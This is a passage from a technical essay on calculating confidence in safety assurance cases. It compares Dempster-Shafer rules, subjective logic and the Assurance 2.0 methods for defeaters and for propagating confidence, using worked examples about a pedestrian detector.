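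The result doesn't depend on a prior. This is convenient, but it means an outlandish claim needs no more evidence than an expected one to reach a belief of 0.8955. An assessor who wants a single probability at the end also has to choose a base rate for the uncertain share, which brings back a weaker form of the prior.

### When the tests disagree

Now let the simulation tests fail, so that they put 0.90 on the claim being false. The products are:

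| | Simulation: claim false (0.90) | Simulation: cannot tell (0.10) |
|---|---|---|
| **Track: claim true (0.95)** | Contradiction, 0.855 | True, 0.095 |
| **Track: cannot tell (0.05)** | False, 0.045 | Cannot tell, 0.005 |

The conflict is 0.855, so only 0.145 of the mass remains. Dividing the remaining masses by 0.145 gives belief 0.66, disbelief 0.31 and uncertainty 0.03. The uncertainty is now lower than either test gave alone, although the two tests contradict each other. The three final shares don't show that the rule discarded 85.5% of the mass.

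The labels also need more care than before. Discounting this result by 0.9 gives 0.59, 0.28 and 0.13. But a contradiction between two tests scored on the same labels is itself a reason to suspect the labels, and discounting afterwards ignores that. An analyst can instead include the labels in the calculation, with 0.9 on "sound" and 0.1 on "cannot tell". The tests now contradict each other only if the labels are sound, so the conflict is 0.9 × 0.855 = 0.7695. Rescaling the remaining 0.2305 gives

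- belief: 0.0855 / 0.2305 = 0.37
- disbelief: 0.0405 / 0.2305 = 0.18
- uncertainty: 0.1045 / 0.2305 = 0.45

Belief that the labels are bad rises from zero to 0.37, which describes what the engineers know much better, using the same rule and inputs. The two ways of handling the labels gave the same answer when both tests passed, so an analyst who tried only that case would not have noticed a difference.

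### The dispute over rescaling

Critics have attacked the rescaling step for decades, mostly with variants of an example by Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, that usually involves two doctors. In the version in *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion*, one source assigns 0.9 to diagnosis A and 0.1 to C, and the other assigns 0.9 to B and 0.1 to C. They agree only on C, with a product of 0.01, and the remaining 0.99 is conflict. Rescaling turns the 0.01 into 1, so C becomes certain even though both sources considered it unlikely.

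The result hardly depends on the doctors' numbers. C would still be certain if each doctor gave it 0.01 or 0.4 instead of 0.1. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) credits Smarandache and Dezert with a general form of the example in which the result does not depend on the numbers at all, and describes this as harder to accept than the original.

Defenders can reply that the inputs are at fault. Each doctor put nothing on the other's diagnosis or on "cannot tell", which implies that the other's diagnosis is impossible. If both are right, only C remains. The result changes greatly if each doctor allows for error by moving a tenth of the mass to "cannot tell". Dempster's rule then gives A and B 0.41 each, C 0.13 and "cannot tell" 0.05. Haenni has argued that Zadeh's example misleads, but *DSmT*, which promotes a rival theory, objects that he solved a modified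 version of the example instead of the original.

Another common reply is that analysts should check the conflict before using the result. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* calls this "trivially true" but says that no theory establishes in advance how much conflict is too much. It also denies that discounting solves the problem when the conflict remains high. The critics have a point about the threshold, but engineers can manage without a theoretical one, since a conflict of 0.855 between two safety tests is obviously worth investigating.

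Other rules keep the conflict in the result. Yager's rule moves it to "cannot tell". Philippe Smets kept Dempster's multiplication but left out the rescaling, so the conflict stays on the empty set, where it can mean that the true answer was not on the list. Proportional redistribution rules return each conflicting product to the answers that produced it, in proportion to their masses. For the detector with a failed simulation, before any allowance for the labels, they give:

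| Rule | True | False | Cannot tell | Left as conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | 0.66 | 0.31 | 0.03 | – |
| Yager | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.86 | – |
| Smets | 0.095 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.855 |
| Proportional redistribution | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.005 | – |

Yager's answer looks the most sensible here, but his rule can give different results depending on the order in which evidence is combined. Suppose that a field trial adds a mass of 0.80 for the claim. Yager's rule gives a belief of 0.78 if the analyst combines the track and simulation tests first and then adds the trial, but 0.10 if the analyst combines the track tests and the trial first and then adds the simulation. Combining all three before reassigning the conflicting mass also gives 0.10. Dempster's rule gives 0.91 in any order. Evidence for an assurance argument arrives over months, so a result that depends on the order of arrival would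 be hard to defend.

If a claim can only be true or false, there is no unlikely third answer that could receive all the belief. The practical danger is that rescaling hides the disagreement between sources. An analyst can avoid this by reporting the amount of conflict alongside the shares of belief assigned to true, to false and to neither specifically.

### Opinions as counts of evidence

Audun Jøsang's subjective logic, which is related to Dempster-Shafer theory, represents an opinion as three numbers for belief, disbelief and uncertainty. The numbers sum to one, so every opinion is a point in a triangle whose corners are full belief, full disbelief and full uncertainty. An opinion also corresponds to a beta distribution over probabilities from 0 to 1, which is flat when there is no evidence and narrows as evidence accumulates.

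Duan, Rayadurgam and colleagues apply this to assurance cases. In Graydon and Holloway's description, the assessor enters an opinion on each item of evidence, and the calculation returns an opinion and a beta distribution for each claim. Duan and colleagues chose the beta distribution because it can take shapes, such as a flat or strongly skewed curve, that the truncated normal distribution used in some Bayesian tools cannot.

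They combine items of evidence for the same claim with Jøsang's consensus operator, which in effect adds up counts. In the formula of Herd and colleagues, a belief of 0.95 with an uncertainty of 0.05 corresponds to 38 favourable items, and a belief of 0.90 with an uncertainty of 0.10 corresponds to 18. If both detector tests pass, the total is 56, and belief is 56/58 = 0.966. Dempster's rule gave 0.995 from the same inputs, so the consensus operator leaves almost seven times as much doubt.

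If the simulation fails, the counts are 38 for and 18 against. Belief is then 38/58 (0.66), disbelief 18/58 (0.31) and uncertainty 2/58 (0.03), the same values that Dempster's rule gave. The uncertainty is so low because it measures how much evidence is missing, and 56 items is a fair amount, however badly they disagree. The calculation suits something that sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. It suits the detector claim less well, because the detector either meets its required miss rate or does not, and we cannot explain why one test campaign failed by counting favourable items.

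Herd and colleagues offer several ways to combine opinions about the same claim. Cumulative fusion, the operator just described, is for sources whose evidence does not overlap. Averaging fusion is for dependent sources. For two passes it gives a belief of 0.933, as if the assessor had averaged the counts instead of adding them. The detector's tests fit neither case properly, because they share their labels but not their test runs.

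Herd and colleagues' treatment of assumptions fits better. The analyst forms one opinion on the claim for the case where the labels are sound and another for the case where they are not, then combines the two using the opinion on the labels. Marking the assumption as used then keeps anyone from discounting for it again higher in the argument.

### Rules for different kinds of argument step

Dempster's rule combines evidence from several sources on one question, but most steps in an assurance argument combine subclaims about different things, such as the removal of hazard A and the removal of hazard B. The methods below therefore require the analyst to specify the type of each step. Graydon and Holloway's survey is the source for all these methods except the work of Guiochet, Wang and their colleagues.

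Ayoub, Chang and colleagues ask the assessor to rate how sufficient and how insufficient each item of evidence is, and they count the remainder as uncertainty. A claim supported by one item takes that item's figures. If several items independently support the same claim, Dempster's rule combines their figures. If each item covers a different part of the claim, the method takes a weighted average.

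In an example from Ayoub and colleagues, a fault tree analysis (a diagram of how faults could combine to cause a failure) scores 0.7 for sufficiency, 0.1 for insufficiency and 0.2 for uncertainty. Testing for the same hazard scores 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Dempster's rule combines these into 0.815, 0.111 and 0.074. Formal verification for the other hazard scores 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and averaging the two hazards' scores gives 0.807, 0.106 and 0.087 for the top claim. Ayoub and colleagues reject an argument when its uncertainty is very high compared with its sufficiency, but they give no exact threshold. They hope that asking about insufficiency as well as sufficiency will reduce confirmation bias, but their only evidence is preliminary experience.

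Cyra and Górski let the assessor use words. One scale is for the decision on a statement (acceptable, tolerable, opposable or rejectable), and another is for confidence in that decision, in six levels from "lack of confidence" to "for sure". A formula turns the pair into belief and plausibility:

belief = confidence × decision

plausibility = 1 − confidence × (1 − decision)

"With high confidence tolerable" has a confidence of 3/5 and a decision value of 2/3. Before a scaling adjustment that Cyra and Górski fitted to an experiment with students, this gives belief 0.4, disbelief 0.2 and uncertainty 0.4. The assessor also rates each step's warrant, in Toulmin's sense, and chooses among four types of step:

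- **Alternative.** Separate lines of argument support the same claim.
- **Complementary.** Each premise covers part of the claim. The rule takes weighted averages of the premises' belief and plausibility.
- **Necessary and sufficient list.** The claim is true if and only if every premise is true. The rule multiplies the beliefs together, and does the same with the plausibilities.
- **Sufficient list.** The premises together establish the claim, but it could be true without them, so a failed premise need not refute it.

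Graydon and Holloway print formulas for two of the types, the complementary step and the necessary and sufficient list, and both formulas multiply the result by the belief in the warrant. A worthless warrant therefore leaves the conclusion at complete uncertainty rather than disbelief. This is sensible because a bad reason for a claim is not a reason against it. Finally, the tool converts the figures back into the nearest words. Cyra and Górski have used the method on arguments about patient safety and privacy in EU-funded projects.

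Guiochet and colleagues simplify the theory by setting disbelief to zero. The assessor enters a confidence for each item at the edge of the argument and a weight for each link. The method then gives one confidence figure for each claim and treats the remainder as uncertainty. If B is the only support for A, confidence in A is confidence in B times the weight. Independent supports combine through the noisy-or formula without leakage. If the claim needs all its supports, they combine through a version of the noisy-and formula. With every weight at 1, the detector's two passed tests give 0.995, and adding the labels as a further requirement gives 0.8955, the same as before.

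Leaving out disbelief lets them run the whole calculation in ordinary Bayesian network software, and they argue that a claim known to be false should not be in a safety case anyway. But the method then loses the distinction that made the theory attractive, between evidence against a claim and missing evidence. If the simulation tests fail, the lowest confidence the assessor can enter for them is zero, so the top claim gets 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, the same as if nobody had run the simulation. This matters less for their stated aim of finding an argument's weak points by varying one input at a time and watching the top claim.

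In a step that needs all its supports, the weights determine how much a missing support lowers confidence, and their average is also the highest confidence the step can reach. This has an odd side effect, because adding a support can lower confidence even when the assessor is certain about it. For example, if a claim has one support of weight 1 and the assessor is certain about that support, confidence in the claim is 1. Adding a minor support of weight 0.1, also certain, lowers the confidence to (1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.55.

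Wang, Guiochet and colleagues extended the approach in *D-S Theory for Argument Confidence Assessment* (2016). They distinguished three types of inference by their effect on confidence and marked the sources of uncertainty on the GSN diagram.

### Grades instead of true and false

Zeng, Lu and Zhong divide the mass among five grades of confidence, from very low to very high, and "unknown". Experts assign the masses through rounds of questionnaires and set the weights by comparing the subclaims' importance. The method divides each weight by the largest one, multiplies the subclaim's masses by the result and moves the remainder to "unknown". It then combines the masses using Dempster's rule and outputs the grade with the most mass.

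Zadeh's problem returns when the method uses five grades of confidence. If one subclaim has 0.9 on very low and 0.1 on medium, and an equally weighted one has 0.9 on very high and 0.1 on medium, combining them puts all the mass on medium. The method also applies Dempster's rule to subclaims about different requirements, as though they were several witnesses to one fact. In the paper's example, the mass on "unknown" ranges from 0 to 0.03 for four requirements of engine software, but is 0.001 for the top claim. Adding requirements that the software has to meet therefore makes the assessor look better informed.

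Nair, Walkinshaw and colleagues use evidential reasoning, an adaptation of Dempster-Shafer theory for decisions with many weighted factors, to grade the trustworthiness and appropriateness of a single item of evidence. The assessor answers checklist questions on a five-point scale and gives a percentage for confidence in each answer. In an example about a hazard log, the answers are "yes" at 80%, "absolutely" at 100%, "maybe" at 50% and "yes" at 80%. The resulting distribution assigns 0.099 to medium, 0.452 to high and 0.281 to very high, and leaves 0.168 unassigned.

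That last figure comes from how evidential reasoning treats weights. Some mass is left unassigned because a factor carries only part of the weight, and some because the assessor's answer was incomplete. The method tracks the two separately, and only the second appears as uncertainty in the result. The mass set aside for weight also reduces the effect of conflicts. With equal weights, the two opposed subclaims give 0.45 very low, 0.10 medium and 0.45 very high under evidential reasoning, whereas Zeng's rule gave medium confidence with certainty. Nair and colleagues surveyed safety experts' opinions of the method but did not test whether its figures were right.

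Applying the methods to the same simple step shows how much their results differ. Suppose a claim needs both of its two supports, and each support has a belief of 0.90, with the remaining 0.10 uncertain. The last column assumes certain warrants and either equal weights or weights of 1.

| Method | The assessor enters | What comes out | Belief in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayoub | Sufficiency and insufficiency of evidence, weights | Sufficiency, insufficiency, uncertainty | 0.90 |
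| Cyra and Górski | Two ratings in words, warrants, type of step | The same two ratings for each claim | 0.81, before scaling |
| Duan | An opinion on each item of evidence | An opinion and a beta distribution | 0.99, using their "or" |
| Guiochet | Confidence in evidence, weights | One confidence figure | 0.81 |
| Zeng | Masses over five grades, weights | The grade with the most mass | 0.99 |
| Nair | Checklist answers with percentages, weights | A distribution over five grades | 0.93 |

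Remaining doubt ranges from 1% to 19%. Multiplication is the natural choice when a claim needs both supports and they are independent, so 0.81 is the easiest figure to defend. Duan and colleagues use "or" in their example of an airport x-ray machine, where the top claim is that all causes of overradiation have been eliminated. Belief is 0.70 in the subclaim about the software and 0.81 in the subclaim about a timer interlock, and combining them with "or" gives 0.94. This would be right if either one alone were enough to prevent an overdose. If the claim needs both, multiplying the beliefs gives 0.57. Neither figure is a fault of the theory. How the analyst reads the step matters more than the choice of calculus, and Graydon and Holloway exploit this in their counterexamples for Ayoub and for Cyra and Górski.

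### One calculation or several?

Bloomfield and Rushby object that methods of this kind use one calculation to assess whether the argument is sound, what evidence counts against it, and how strongly the evidence supports it. Assurance 2.0 assesses these separately. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) cites Bloomfield and Rushby for the view that confidence "cannot be reduced to a single attribute or measurement".

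Cyra and Górski's formulas can give the same result for steps with different problems. A step with perfect premises and a belief of 0.9 in its warrant gives belief 0.9 and uncertainty 0.1, and so does a step with a perfect warrant and one premise at 0.9. The first step needs its reasoning repaired and the second needs more evidence, but a reader can't tell which is needed from the figures on the conclusion. Counter-evidence does get its own share, but the detector with a failed simulation still scored 0.66 in favour, even though the engineers' next job is to find out why the simulation failed.

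The case for a single calculation is strongest while the evidence is incomplete, because a staged method cannot give a final figure until the team has dealt with the objections to the argument, and some of these remain open for much of a project. Herd and colleagues want to assess confidence even when measurements are missing, partial or contradictory, and to carry the uncertainty up through the argument instead of waiting for it to be resolved. *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* (2018) applies a similar idea to security. The analyst marks each goal in a GSN diagram with the number of defeaters ruled out and the total number, then uses these to calculate the shares of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If someone discovers an attack that could compromise safety, disbelief rises immediately.

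*Certus* (2025), a language for writing confidence calculations that represents levels of confidence as fuzzy sets, also includes defeaters in the calculation. Each defeater has its own level of confidence and lowers confidence in its parent claim. Before calculating, the software checks the analyst's formulas against twelve rules for how defeaters should behave. This guards against formulas in which a defeater raises confidence, but it does not test whether the analyst has identified the right defeaters. Diemert and Weber estimate that *Certus* takes less effort on average than the Bayesian and Dempster-Shafer methods they compared, but that its worst case is more complex.

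The staged approach is compatible with Dempster-Shafer arithmetic. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which uses Assurance 2.0, lists the theory beside Bayesian networks as a possible quantitative technique. The disagreement is mainly about when to calculate. A large uncertain share helps a team decide what to test next because it indicates missing evidence. But a disbelief of 0.31 comes from a specific failed test. When someone is deciding whether to release the detector, the argument should address that test explicitly before anyone combines its result with the favorable ones.

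## What does Assurance 2.0 check before it assigns a number?

In Assurance 2.0, assessors put a number on an argument only after it has passed several checks that need no final confidence figure. Bloomfield and Rushby introduced the method in a manifesto, *Assurance 2.0* (2020), and have revised it several times since. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, based confidence on three perspectives rather than a single measure. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, have four:

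- **Logical:** do the evidence and the reasoning establish the top claim?
- **Dialectical:** what objections are there, and has someone answered them?
- **Residual risks:** which objections remain, and how much harm could they do?
- **Probabilistic:** how strongly does the argument support the claim?

The Assurance 2.0 papers differ on whether to check the logic or the objections first, and a team will move back and forth between the two while building the case.

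The early checks are strict because testing alone cannot show that the software is reliable enough. A catastrophic failure on an airliner has to be rarer than about once in a billion flight hours, and Bloomfield and Rushby calculate that showing this by testing would take around 115,000 years. Testing becomes feasible only if the assurance case has already given engineers good reason to believe that the software contains few or no critical faults.

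### Making each argument step deductive

Take the skeletal case from Goodenough and colleagues, in which a system is safe because the developers have eliminated hazard A and hazard B. The step fails if there is a hazard C, or if A and B together cause a problem that neither causes alone. Assurance 2.0 requires the writer to state the missing conditions in a sideclaim. Here the sideclaim is that the developers have identified every hazard and that the argument covers them both singly and in combination. The step then has the form

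(sideclaim and all subclaims) implies parent claim

This is deductive, meaning that if everything on the left is true, the parent claim must be true. Most steps in assurance arguments are only inductive. Bloomfield and Rushby object that every inductive step contains an anonymous doubt, because without that doubt the step would be deductive.

Adding a sideclaim gives the doubt a definite place in the argument, where the developers can support the sideclaim with evidence about their hazard analysis and a critic can attack it. The doubt remains, since nobody can be certain that a list of hazards is complete. If a step can't be made deductive, *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) tells the writer to flag it as inductive and treat it with special care.

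The 2024 version allows only five kinds of step: making a vague claim precise, replacing a claim about one model of the system with a claim about another, splitting a claim into parts, calculating, and bringing in evidence. Because there are so few kinds, software can check that the argument is logically valid, which mostly means that everything connects to one top claim and every branch ends properly. To be sound, the argument also needs true premises, and checking those requires a person to read the written justification of each step.

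The prototype tool, Clarissa/ASCE, treats every step as sound until someone attaches an objection. Objectors therefore have to specify what is wrong, and the tool keeps a record of it. But the diagram looks the same whether the assessors approved a step or never read it.

### What "indefeasible" demands

Bloomfield and Rushby want the judgement that an argument is sound to be indefeasible, meaning that no credible new information would change it. Some doubts may remain, provided the developers have identified them and are confident they would not change the decision. Developers and assessors can also use this standard to decide when to stop.

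High confidence alone doesn't meet this standard. An engineer might be 95% sure that the pedestrian detector's labelled data is sound because the firm that labelled it has a good reputation. But the engineer knows that a short audit could turn up serious omissions and change the decision. The judgement is therefore defeasible until the audit or other evidence rules out such omissions.

### Raising and answering a defeater

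A small part of the detector argument, again with invented details, shows how objections work:

- **Parent claim:** the detector meets its required miss rate in daylight and dry weather on city streets.
- **Subclaim:** in the track tests, the detector missed a smaller share of pedestrians than the limit allows.
- **Sideclaim:** the tests represent those conditions, there were enough of them, and the labelled data is sound.

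A detector slightly worse than the limit could still do well in the tests by chance, so these premises do not strictly guarantee the parent claim. The writer can usually fix this by including the statistics in the claim, for example by claiming 95% statistical confidence that the miss rate is below the limit.

Now an engineer suspects that the people who labelled the images overlooked pedestrians half hidden behind parked cars. If the detector misses the same pedestrians, nobody counts those misses, so the measured miss rate is too low. The engineer adds this doubt to the sideclaim as a defeater.

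*Eliminative argumentation*, an older method, sorts defeaters by their target, as *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) explains. A rebutting defeater gives a reason a claim might be false, such as a failed simulation test. An undermining defeater gives a reason to distrust the evidence, as the objection about the labels does. An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt the inference from the evidence to the claim. For example, everyone on the test track was an adult walking upright, so the results may not carry over to city streets.

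Until the defeater is resolved, the tool marks both the sideclaim and the parent claim as unsupported, however much other evidence there is. A failed simulation test would also leave the parent claim unsupported.

To settle the objection about the labels, a second team relabels a random sample of the images. There are three likely outcomes:

- The team finds no missing pedestrians. The engineers mark the defeater as refuted and keep the audit in the case for anyone who later has the same worry. A critic could still object that the second team has the same blind spots as the first, and that objection would need its own answer.
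- The team finds many missing pedestrians, which confirms the defeater. The parent claim stays unsupported but does not become false, because the detector might still meet its miss rate. The engineers have to correct the labels and score the tests again.
- The team finds a few, too few to push the miss rate over the limit even if the detector missed every similar pedestrian. The engineers may then accept the defeater as a residual concern.

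*Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording the reason for setting a defeater aside, along with the assumptions behind that reason. Reviewers can then check the reasoning and reopen the question if circumstances change.

### Grading what remains

To accept a residual concern, the developers have to show that its risk is below some threshold. The risk combines the chance that they were wrong to set the concern aside with the worst harm that could follow. Bloomfield and Rushby use four grades, shown here with invented examples for the detector:

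| Grade | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | A single concern is above the threshold | The labels regularly omit children |
| Minor | A single concern is below the threshold, but many together might exceed it | One image omits a half-hidden pedestrian |
| Manageable | A group of minor concerns is below the threshold in number and combined severity | Ten such images |
| Negligible | Even many similar concerns together are below the threshold | Outlines drawn slightly too wide |

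Developers have to remove any significant concern or reduce its risk. At the final assessment, the only residual concerns allowed are negligible ones and manageable groups of minor ones. Bloomfield and Rushby's example of minor concerns is warnings from an automatic code checker that people have to review by hand, where ten might be acceptable but a hundred would not. Assessors then leave the residual concerns out of the logical check. They can also leave them out of the later calculation, or give a figure for their confidence that a concern will have no effect.

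### What the test showed and what it means

Evidence normally enters the argument in two steps. First, it supports a measured claim, which states what the evidence is, such as "the tests reached the specified coverage of the code". The measured claim then supports a useful claim, which states what the evidence means, such as "the software contains no unreachable code".

Bloomfield and Rushby use a well-known wartime example to show why the distinction matters. The US Army Air Force wanted to know where extra armour would best help its aircraft survive, and had counted the bullet holes in damaged aircraft that returned. There were 1.11 holes per square foot in the engines, 1.55 in the fuel system and 1.73 in the fuselage. The data came only from aircraft that survived, so the measured claim it supports is that an aircraft can take heavy damage to the fuselage and still return. Aircraft with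 heavy engine damage had mostly not come back, so the useful claim is that the engines needed the armour. The measured claim can seem to be that the fuselage takes the heaviest damage of the three, which would lead to the wrong useful claim, that the fuselage needs the armour.

Once both claims are properly worded, the assessor has to judge how strongly the measured claim, E, supports the useful claim, C. The obvious figure is the posterior, P(C given E), which is confidence in the useful claim once the evidence is in. But the posterior can be high simply because confidence was already high beforehand. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore use confirmation measures, which assess how much the evidence itself contributes. One of them comes from codebreaking by I. J. Good and Alan Turing in the Second World War:

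Good's measure = log [P(E given C) / P(E given not-C)]

It is zero if the evidence is equally likely whether the claim is true or false, and it rises as the evidence better distinguishes the two. The table compares three cases using base-10 logarithms. The track tests assume sound labels, and the software tests use the recalculated figures from the test oracle example. The easy tests are a new invented case: an assessor already 98% confident in a detector gives it tests that most bad detectors would pass.

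| Evidence | Confidence before | Pass if claim true | Pass if claim false | Confidence after a pass | Good's measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track tests | 50% | 95% | 5% | 95% | 1.28 |
| Software tests | 98.5% | 97.3% | 14.1% | 99.8% | 0.84 |
| Easy tests | 98% | 95% | 60% | 98.7% | 0.20 |

Passing the easy tests leaves the assessor 98.7% confident, since

(0.98 × 0.95) / (0.98 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.60) = 0.931 / 0.943 = 98.7%

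That is higher than the 95% after the track tests, but the easy tests contributed only 0.7 percentage points of it. The track tests are the weakest evidence of the three when judged by the posterior, but the strongest when judged by Good's measure. To use Good's measure, the assessor must also consider how often a bad detector would pass, which helps guard against confirmation bias.

Another measure, due to Keynes, is log [P(C given E) / P(C)]. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an expert who moves from neutral (50%) to confident (90%). This change scores 0.26, which they call "rather lukewarm", but even complete certainty would score only 0.30 from a starting point of 50%. Good's measure for the same change is 0.95. A threshold on either measure is therefore hard to interpret unless the assessor knows what scores were possible.

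The same reasoning helps a team choose its next piece of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby show that a second result raises confidence most when it would be unlikely given only the first result, but likely if the claim is also true. In the detector network with shared labels, a pass on the track makes a pass in simulation 85% likely, so the simulation pass raises confidence only from 88.2% to 92.4%.

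Sceptics doubt that people can judge such probabilities, and often cite an experiment about a woman called Linda. Most people who are told that Linda was a politically active student think she is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Bloomfield and Rushby favour a later explanation, that people are judging how much the description supports each statement, and take this as a sign that confirmation measures come naturally. However, they say that an assurance case should not accept the combined claim about Linda, because nothing supports the part about the bank. Assessors would therefore have to resist this natural judgement whenever a claim joins a well-supported part to an unsupported one.

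### Why a count of doubts is not a probability

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein developed eliminative argumentation, which relies on defeaters throughout. It draws on Francis Bacon's idea, from 1620, of establishing a theory by refuting the reasons why it might be false. In a safety case, this means trying to refute the claim that the system is unsafe. Their measure of confidence, described in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024), is called a Baconian probability. It is written x|y, where x is the number of defeaters resolved and y the number identified.

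Despite its name, this score is not a probability. Suppose the detector team has resolved nine of its ten defeaters, for a score of 9|10, and the tenth is the possibility that the labels are bad. That defeater could invalidate every test, so 90% confidence would be far too high. The team could also split one resolved defeater into eleven trivial variants and reach 19|20 without learning anything. A careless team that thought of only three doubts and resolved them all would score 3|3, because the count leaves out doubts that nobody identified. Resolving another defeater on a fixed list is progress, but the method doesn't define how much confidence it adds.

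The manifesto related confidence to the number and severity of the defeaters a team had dealt with. By 2022 Bloomfield and Rushby were warning that a team could inflate the count with trivially different defeaters. They compare the search for defeaters to hazard analysis, which engineers judge by the quality of the method and the care taken rather than by how many hazards it finds. They therefore prefer systematic searches, for example through known fallacies or past system failures.

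Assurance 2.0 still allows eliminative arguments. A writer can attach the exact negation of a claim as a defeater and then refute it. Bloomfield and Rushby cite Millet and colleagues' successful use of eliminative argumentation on the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider.

### How sure is sure enough to call a claim true?

The logical check treats a claim as true, false or unsupported, but an assessor's confidence comes in degrees. Someone therefore has to decide how much confidence is enough to call a claim true. Bloomfield and Rushby require the weight of evidence to cross "some threshold", but neither their 2024 paper nor their 2025 report on quantifying confidence gives a value for it.

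Bloomfield and Rushby's examples don't establish how much confidence a claim needs to pass the logical check. In the 2025 report, they would reject a sideclaim with 0.01% confidence as unsound but are willing to calculate with one at 85%. They also recalculate a published argument in which one subclaim has only 48% confidence, without objecting that it should have failed the check.

The choice of cut-off matters because small doubts add up. If the cut-off is 95% and an argument needs fourteen independent premises that each just reach it, the probability that all fourteen are true is 0.95¹⁴, or 49%. It is then slightly more likely than not that at least one premise is false, even though every premise passed. In a case with 132 independent items of evidence, which Diemert and Weber used as a typical number, each item would need about 99.96% confidence to give 95% confidence in all of them.

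Bloomfield and Rushby could reply that indefeasibility is a different kind of standard from a probability. Someone who holds one of a million lottery tickets is almost certain that it will lose, but the draw could still change their mind, so no probability short of certainty would make that belief indefeasible. This is a fair point, but assessors still have to decide which new information is too unlikely to count as "credible", and two careful assessors could disagree.

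The standard for evidence also depends on the stakes. Bloomfield and Rushby say that a case remains sound when developers relax the evidence for a less critical system, so two sound cases can rest on very different amounts of evidence. The probability calculated afterwards should reflect some of this difference, but a reader can't tell from it what standard the premises had to meet. A team could fix this by writing down, before it sees the results, what evidence it will accept for each claim and which residual risks it will tolerate.

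## How does Assurance 2.0 calculate confidence through an argument?

Once an argument has passed its logical check, Assurance 2.0 calculates confidence from the bottom up. Assessors first estimate their confidence in each assumption, and in each useful claim given the evidence for it. At each higher step, a rule calculates confidence in the parent claim from confidence in the subclaims and the sideclaim. Bloomfield and Rushby replaced their first rules because they made almost any large argument look weak.

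### The earlier rules

In their 2022 report, Bloomfield and Rushby offered a choice of two rules. The product rule multiplies the confidences in all the premises, meaning the subclaims and the sideclaim. The sum-of-doubts rule adds up the doubts instead:

confidence in the parent claim = c₁ × c₂ × … × cₙ

doubt in the parent claim = d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ, up to a maximum of 1

Here c is confidence in one premise and d is doubt in it. Both rules estimate the probability that every premise is true. The product is exact if the premises are independent. The sum of doubts does not require independence, because the probability that at least one premise is false cannot exceed the sum of the individual probabilities.

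If a step has ten subclaims at 95% confidence and a sideclaim at 100%, the product rule gives 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60%, and the sum of doubts gives 1 − (10 × 0.05) = 50%.

Confidence falls further with each level up the argument. In an example from the 2022 report, each step has three subclaims and a sideclaim, and everything at the bottom has 99% confidence. The product rule gives 96% one level up, 85% at the second level, just over half at the third and less than 8% at the fourth, where the argument rests on 256 items. The sum of doubts leaves no confidence at the fourth level.

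These low figures limited how the result could be used. The same report describes Conservative Bayesian Inference, a statistical method that predicts future reliability from confidence that the system has no critical faults and a record of failure-free operation. The method needs confidence above 90% to give useful predictions, and Bloomfield and Rushby expected that level to be difficult to reach with their own rules. They left the final judgement to people looking at the whole case.

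Under both rules, the result depends only on the items at the bottom of the argument, not on how the argument is arranged. Deleting a whole branch, including its evidence, therefore raises confidence in the top claim. In their 2024 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby reply that a step missing a necessary branch is no longer deductive, so the developers would have to repair it and the assessors would then revise their figures. This is true, but it means people have to make the correction by hand.

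DO-178C illustrates the problem. For the more critical levels of aircraft software, developers show that the code meets detailed low-level requirements and that these meet the high-level ones. For less critical software, they show directly that the code meets the high-level requirements. Two small steps are more convincing than one large one, but they also add premises, and both rules deduct confidence for these. Assessors could compensate by multiplying the result of a step by a factor they choose.

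The 2022 report also says that any good estimate should lie between the two rules' results. This fails when premises share a cause. In one of the report's own examples, an operating system kernel keeps tasks apart in both time and memory. If the kernel works, both subclaims are probably true, so two subclaims at 90% could have nearly a 90% chance of both being true, while the product rule gives 81%. A shared cause makes two separate requirements more likely to hold together, although it weakens two lines of evidence for the same claim.

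In August 2025, Bloomfield and Rushby added a note to the 2024 paper withdrawing both rules for general use. Their December 2025 report, revised in March 2026, sets out the replacements. They now think that logic and probability should treat the subclaims differently: the logical check requires every subclaim to be true, whatever its purpose, while the calculation should depend on why the step has several subclaims. They still suggest the old rules as a supplementary check, because a sharp fall in confidence can point to a weak subclaim or an overloaded step.

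### Counting the ways a claim could be false

The new method starts from concerns, which Bloomfield and Rushby define as specific scenarios in which the parent claim is false. Each has a subjective probability, and together these probabilities make up the doubt in the claim. Evidence for a subclaim rules out some of the scenarios, and confidence in the parent claim rises by the probability of those scenarios.

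They draw this as a rectangle full of small circles, with one circle for each concern. A coloured patch covers the concerns that one subclaim removes, and its area is the confidence that the subclaim provides. If two subclaims support the same parent claim, the total area is

confidence in the parent claim = a + b − overlap

where a and b are the areas of the two patches. Without the subtraction, concerns that both subclaims remove would count twice. The difficulty is in estimating the overlap.

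Suppose each of two subclaims removes 49% of the concerns. Together they remove 49% if they remove exactly the same concerns, and 98% if they have none in common. If they are independent, the second also removes 49% of the concerns that the first removes, so the overlap is 0.49 × 0.49, or about 24%, and the total is 49% + 49% − 24% = 74%.

### Several supports for one claim

The independent case gives the rule for diverse evidence, such as testing and static analysis (examining code without running it) as two ways to show that software contains no unreachable code. Putting a × b for the overlap and rearranging gives

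doubt in the parent claim = d₁ × d₂ × … × dₙ

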